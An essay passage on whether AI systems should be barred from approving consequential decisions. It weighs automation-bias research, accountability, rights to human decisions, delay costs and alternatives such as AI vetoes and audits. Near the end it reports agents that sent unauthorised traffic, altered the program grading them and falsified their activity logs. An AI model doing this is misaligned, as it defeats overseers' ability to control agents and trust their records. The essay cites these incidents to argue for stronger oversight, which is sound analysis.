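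Deciding first can also make people stubborn. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists and found that those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Deciding first can therefore keep reviewers from adopting the AI's mistakes, but it also makes them less likely to use the AI to correct their own.

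*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) may help explain why people struggle to combine the two judgments. The researchers recruited 703 people online to play a card game in which they made a guess, saw how confident an AI system was, and could then revise it. The system helped more when its confidence was broadly in line with the players' own. People seem to use advice poorly when it conflicts with their sense of how sure they should be, even when the advice is sound.

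Requiring written reasons is a popular remedy, and California's duty to corroborate a dismissal comes close to it. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) gives the remedy some support. In its flight simulation experiment, students made fewer errors of this kind when they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But AI can now supply the reasons as well as the recommendation. Most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial gave plausible reasons, and 77% of them had taken at least one from the agent. Reasons written before the reviewer sees the agent's argument would be better evidence of her own thinking. Requiring her to name the best argument against the recommendation might also help, though she could ask the agent for that too.

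Explaining how the program works has helped people less than hoped. In The Parliament Magazine, researchers described an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. But child welfare experts in Britain did correct erroneous advice, according to the same article. Their expertise and their information about the family probably helped them more than an explanation of the software would have.

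There is less evidence on time limits. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure*, Rosbach and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology specialists estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI. In about 7% of cases, wrong advice led a specialist to abandon a correct judgment. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it seemed to make the errors larger. A minimum review time might therefore help, although reviewers can let the time pass without examining the case. Limiting how many cases they handle in a day more directly addresses the reason they hurry.

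In the University of Washington experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test meant to reveal unconscious bias. The test takes a few minutes, but the reduction is modest, and the test would not help with errors unrelated to prejudice.

A second reviewer, which the AI Act requires for matches from remote biometric identification, helps more when the two people make different mistakes. If each catches 30% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 51%, because both miss only 70% of 70%. If they overlook the same subtle flaws, the second reviewer adds almost nothing. In another flight simulation, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), found that crews of two made about as many automation-related errors as people flying alone. The two crew members were watching the same instruments, much as two approvers might read the same AI summary.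 Giving the second reviewer the original papers and hiding the first reviewer's answer should make their mistakes more independent. An organisation can check this by planting the same flaws in both reviewers' work and counting how many both miss.

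## Arguments for and against barring AI approval

Human approvers miss many errors, but that alone doesn't determine whether a bar on AI approval is a good rule, because some arguments on each side don't depend on how many errors the approver catches.

### Someone who can be punished

Rosenbacke and colleagues think whoever controls an AI system should have something to lose if they fail to stop it. They distinguish answerability, the duty to explain a decision, from accountability, which also requires that a bad explanation can lead to a correction or a sanction. An AI system can produce an explanation, often a good one, but nobody can fine it or strike it off a professional register. If the grant fund's program approved a fraudulent application, the fund could switch it off to protect future money, but the prospect of being switched off would probably not have made the program more careful.

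One reply is that an organisation can answer for its software. Wang (2026) argues in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that authority over an action should belong to whoever bears its legal and commercial consequences. Wang, who is also promoting a particular approval scheme, means an organisation, such as the bank or hospital that uses a model. By this reasoning, a bank could let a program approve loans if the bank paid for the program's mistakes. Coglianese (2021) suggests in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* that responsible use of machine learning might improve democratic accountability. An agency has to specify its program's goals, which gives the public something definite to criticise. But a large company may treat a fine as a running cost, while a doctor who could lose her licence has a personal reason to read the file.

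A more troubling objection is that the named person may take the blame for something she could not control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the nearest human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technology at her own expense.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives the example of the destroyer USS John McCain's 2017 collision with another ship, in which ten sailors died. The destroyer's new navigation system had been making errors, so the captain used it in manual mode, unaware that this removed several safeguards. Helmsmen then transferred the steering between stations without realising it, partly because the notice showing who had control was in tiny type. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, and later committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing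 a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

An insurer's doctor who has to approve 400 refusals a day is in a similar position if she cannot slow the queue. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) recommends that the law consider how effective an arrangement for human involvement is when assigning responsibility, to avoid scapegoating people. The doctor could answer for the errors she had a fair chance of finding, and the manager who set her quota could answer for the rest. This objection is a strong one against a rule that requires only a person's name on the decision, but letting AI approve the refusals would not by itself make the manager answer for them.

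Punishing bad outcomes can also make people too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. They would judge an approver by whether she disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, even if the decision turned out badly.

### Whether people are owed a human decision

Some European lawyers regard a human decision as a matter of dignity. As Crootof and colleagues explain, the legal scholar Lee Bygrave traces the EU's restrictions on automated decisions to a fear that organisations will treat a person as her "data shadow", the image of her in their records. The strong form of this argument holds that having a person decide shows respect regardless of the result, which is hard to maintain if the director of the grant fund just clicks through a list at midnight.

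The weaker version of the argument is more convincing because it depends on what the person does. A person can listen to an applicant, notice what the application form left out and give reasons for the decision. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle, and that automated decisions rely too heavily on what can be counted. An automated decision about the allotment society could give too much weight to the seven years left on its lease and too little to the neighbours' flooded gardens, which might be mentioned only in a letter.

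*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging a rule derived from data by how far it takes account of the individual, how uncertain it is, and how much harm it could do. This supports human attention for unusual and serious cases, but gives little support for having a person approve every routine decision, such as a parking permit.

The American law professor Aziz Huq is the main opponent of a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers four possible grounds for it: accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part, the need for reasoned and individual treatment, and the effects on society as a whole. He finds that none justifies a general right.

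Huq acknowledges the best-known counterexample, in which an automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, and she was refused federal housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into the result. But if everyone could demand human review, people whom the program had rightly refused would demand it too, and some would succeed. People with money and education might appeal most often. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* makes the same point about wealthy parents who challenge grades their children deserved. Human review could therefore increase the total number of errors, even if it corrected the most publicized ones.

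Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". An agency would have to avoid flawed training data, meet the industry's usual performance standards, and respect privacy, equality and fair procedure. If Taylor won on this basis, the agency would have to repair the program, which would also help others it had wrongly flagged. But she would need statistical evidence that she probably couldn't afford to collect, and she needed somewhere to live in the meantime.

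His argument also covers fewer decisions than its title suggests. It concerns government decisions, and he considers machines suitable mainly where an agency makes many similar decisions and has enough past data to predict something measurable. He would not use them for moral judgments. A legislature could accept his argument and still require that a person decide whether to waive a lease condition or launch a missile.

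### What if the program is more accurate?

Coglianese and Lehr (2017) expect machine learning to make government more accurate and efficient and to reduce human bias, though they want officials to keep opportunities to engage empathically with the public. Human decision-making is a poor standard to defend. Coglianese and Lai point out in *Assessing Automated Administration* that individuals and groups are both prone to well-documented errors, some of which have led to tragedies. If officials decide 10,000 cases with 90% accuracy and a program would reach 95%, keeping the officials causes 500 more mistakes.

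Woods (2022) argues that people routinely prefer a worse-performing human to a better-performing machine, including in courts and hospitals, and that this prejudice is harmful. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 stopped using a highly effective program for identifying defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to relying on human judgment and found defective pipes far less often.

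The best reply is that accuracy requires a right answer. Workers who dig up a pipe can see whether it is defective, but no evidence the grant fund could gather would show whether flooded gardens justify waiving a lease condition. The fund could measure something else, such as whether projects finish within budget, but its program might then favour charities that employ professional managers. Solove and Matsumi warn that relying on quantifiable data can change the nature of the decision in this way.

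A bar on approval still lets AI examine the case, but requiring a person to approve the decision may not combine the program's accuracy with human judgment. Crootof and colleagues describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", in which policymakers add a person to make up for the machine's weaknesses without considering how the two will affect each other. The person may then slow the machine down and add her own bias, while the machine's speed leaves her no time to think. The experiments on people who decide with AI suggest that this often happens.

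Crootof and colleagues want rule-makers to state what job the person has in a decision and to equip her for it. They do not conclude that people should be removed. If the director's job is to catch errors, she needs the original papers and training in how the program fails. If her job is to give applicants reasons, she needs time to talk to them. Most bars on AI approval specify who must consent but not which of these jobs she is supposed to do.

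### Gradual delegation and convenient labels

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that organisations give control away "one delegation at a time". The grant fund might let its program approve awards up to £1,000, then up to £5,000, then all renewals. Each change seems small beside the last, and nobody votes to give the program control of the fund's awards. With a fixed list of reserved decisions, someone has to openly propose and defend each change.

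*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), from a research laboratory at the bank Santander, calculates what share of a process's total working time the organisation has automated. At 80% or more, the process triggers a warning of "automation debt", meaning that staff may no longer be able to take over if the software fails. But the warning does not appear if regulation requires a person to be involved in at least one step. In the paper's example of a five-step loan process, people supervise only the underwriting and the other four steps account for 80% of the time, yet no warning appears.

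That exception shows a weakness in fixed lists. The organisation may believe it is safe because a person still signs, even if AI does all the work leading up to the signature. Lists also go out of date. One written in 2020 would probably not mention the standing instructions that AI agents now follow for months after their author has changed jobs.

An organisation can also avoid the bar by calling the program's decision a recommendation and having someone confirm it. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on research showing that organisations sometimes adopt respectable-looking procedures that have little to do with how they work. Refusals can be relabelled too. A fund can truthfully report that AI has never refused anyone if its program closes applications as "incomplete" before the director sees them.

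A bar can address relabelling by defining a reserved decision by its effect, as the Court of Justice did with SCHUFA's scores. The fund's rule could apply to anything that ends an application, whatever the fund calls it. The fund would then need records of what the director changed and why, which makes the rule more work to follow. The risk of relabelling is a good argument against a carelessly worded bar, but relabelling could also be used to evade a duty of human review.

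### When the examiner and the approver are related

NASA requires a separate team to check any software whose failure could endanger astronauts. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that this team has its own managers and budget because technical independence alone is not enough. An AI system that approves the work of a closely related system is not even technically independent of it.

A second reviewer, whether a person or an AI system, adds little if they miss the same flaws as the first. A second approval from a copy of the AI examiner would therefore give the company almost no extra protection.

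This argument is sound, but it doesn't justify barring all AI systems from approving. A person who reads only the examining model's summary isn't independent either, and a model from another developer that received the raw test results might catch more than she would. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues reply that AI systems tend to fail together in unfamiliar or hostile conditions, while people add protection because they fail differently. That is plausible, but a company would have to confirm it by testing reviewers with planted flaws.

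### The cost of waiting

Human approval takes up a larger share of the total time as AI speeds up everything else. Amdahl's law describes this effect. It was meant for computer programs in which extra processors can speed up only some of the work, but the arithmetic applies to any process with one slow step.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 20 of which go on human approval. AI makes the other 80 days of work ten times faster, so they shrink to 8. The project now takes 28 days, which makes it about 3.6 times faster. In general, if approval takes a fraction *a* of the original time and everything else becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes

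1 / (*a* + (1 − *a*) / *s*)

times faster. Here that is 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. Even if the other work took no time at all, the 20 days would remain, so the project could never become more than 5 times faster.

Approval took 20% of the total time at first and now takes 71%. A rival that let AI approve instantly would finish in 8 days instead of 28. Pressure to drop human approval therefore increases as AI improves, even if the approver works as fast as before.

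However, some of the 20 days in this calculation may be avoidable. If the approver reads for 2 days and the papers sit on her desk for 18, the company could appoint more approvers or give her more time to review. Without the wait, the project would take 10 days, ten times faster than before, with the same amount of reading. But AI may also produce ten times as many proposals, and then even a diligent approver will fall behind.

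Delay can also be useful. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could require people to approve individual trades to slow high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team needed to check it. They also want each company to state in advance which checks it must finish before the next major step. In May 2026, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from its agents, but they did not understand its significance until July. A company that trains a new model every few weeks could have started the next one before anyone understood the problem with the last.

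The harm from delay depends on who is waiting. A patient who needs a scan may suffer because a doctor has not opened her file, while a company that releases a model two weeks late mostly loses money.

### Alternatives to a flat bar

The grant fund could let a program approve awards of up to £5,000 and leave larger ones to the director. If 700 of 1,000 applications are for £5,000 or less, she can spend her time on the other 300. This answers the objection about delay and, if the program is better at routine cases, the objection about accuracy. But the 700 applicants who wanted a person to decide would not get one. Applicants might also split a £20,000 project into four £5,000 applications, and the fund could keep raising the limit, which would bring back the problem of gradual delegation.

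Risk is harder to measure than money. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues score a job from 0 to 1 on each of four risks, such as losing know-how or public trust. They would automate the job only if every score is below 0.70, the weighted average is below 0.60, and automation brings a sufficient net benefit. They admit that they chose the weights themselves, so another bank could reasonably reach a different answer for the same job.

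**An AI veto without AI approval** would let a program block a proposal, but only a person could approve one. This answers the objection that people miss errors, and someone remains answerable for every approval. It doesn't save any time. It works well for a suspicious payment or training run, where a short stop usually does little harm. In a grant fund, though, a veto would mean that a program had refused the applicant. The allotment society would not get a human decision unless the director could overrule the program, and then the veto would be only a warning.

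Joint approval goes further, because the program has to assess every proposal and agree before it can pass. If the director misses 30% of flawed applications and the program misses 20%, and their mistakes are independent, only 6% get past both. But if each wrongly rejects 5% of sound applications, almost 10% of those will be refused. Joint approval therefore suits decisions where a wrongful approval is much worse than a wrongful refusal, such as releasing a dangerous model. It answers the objection about related systems only if the program that approves did not also prepare the file. The director may also read less carefully if she expects the program to catch what she misses.

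With an audit, the program decides at once and people later check a sample of its decisions, which removes nearly all of the delay. This also suits Huq's concern with a program's overall performance, because auditors can find patterns that nobody would notice in a single file, such as a refusal rate twice as high for rural charities. But an audit cannot undo an operation or recall a missile, and a wrongly refused applicant outside the sample gets no help unless she can appeal. Someone must also be responsible for the decisions the program made before the audit.

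The fund could combine these by letting the AI approve small awards, subject to audits, and having the director approve large ones. That seems better than a flat bar if mistakes are small and reversible. For rare decisions with severe consequences, a flat bar takes little time and is easier to enforce than a threshold that people can argue about.

### Should the bar lapse when AI proves reliable?

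If a bar rests only on the fear that AI will make more mistakes than people, it should end when AI makes fewer. If it exists so that someone can be punished, or because applicants are owed a human decision, greater reliability does not remove that reason. A legislature should therefore state its reasons when it adopts the bar. Otherwise, supporters and opponents will later disagree about what AI must be shown to do before the bar is lifted.

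A fair test would compare the program alone with a person who uses the program's advice, since the bar usually leaves such a person making the decision. Both would decide the same cases, and assessors would judge the results without knowing which of them had decided each case. The organisation should set the pass mark beforehand, as medical researchers do when they register a trial, so that nobody can change it to fit the result.

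Showing that a program rarely makes serious errors takes many cases. If it makes none in *n* independent cases, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of serious errors is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 decisions without a serious error. A large health insurer could collect those quickly, but an AI company that decides on six model releases a year would need 500 years, and the program would change many times during that period.

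A record of good decisions also becomes weaker evidence when the developer updates the model or new kinds of cases appear. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues propose re-evaluating automated jobs every quarter. The evidence has to come from records that the AI system cannot alter. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, agents under evaluation in July 2026 changed the program grading them and falsified their activity logs.

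It would be unwise to let the bar lapse automatically when a program passes its test, because the supplier would have a strong incentive to train the program for the test, and no person would have decided to give up the reserved decision. It would be safer to let the program approve a narrow class of cases for a fixed period, such as a year, after which the permission expires unless a named person renews it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar expiry date for the instructions that AI agents follow. Before the permission takes effect, the organisation should also decide who will compensate people for the program's mistakes and who can lose their job over them.
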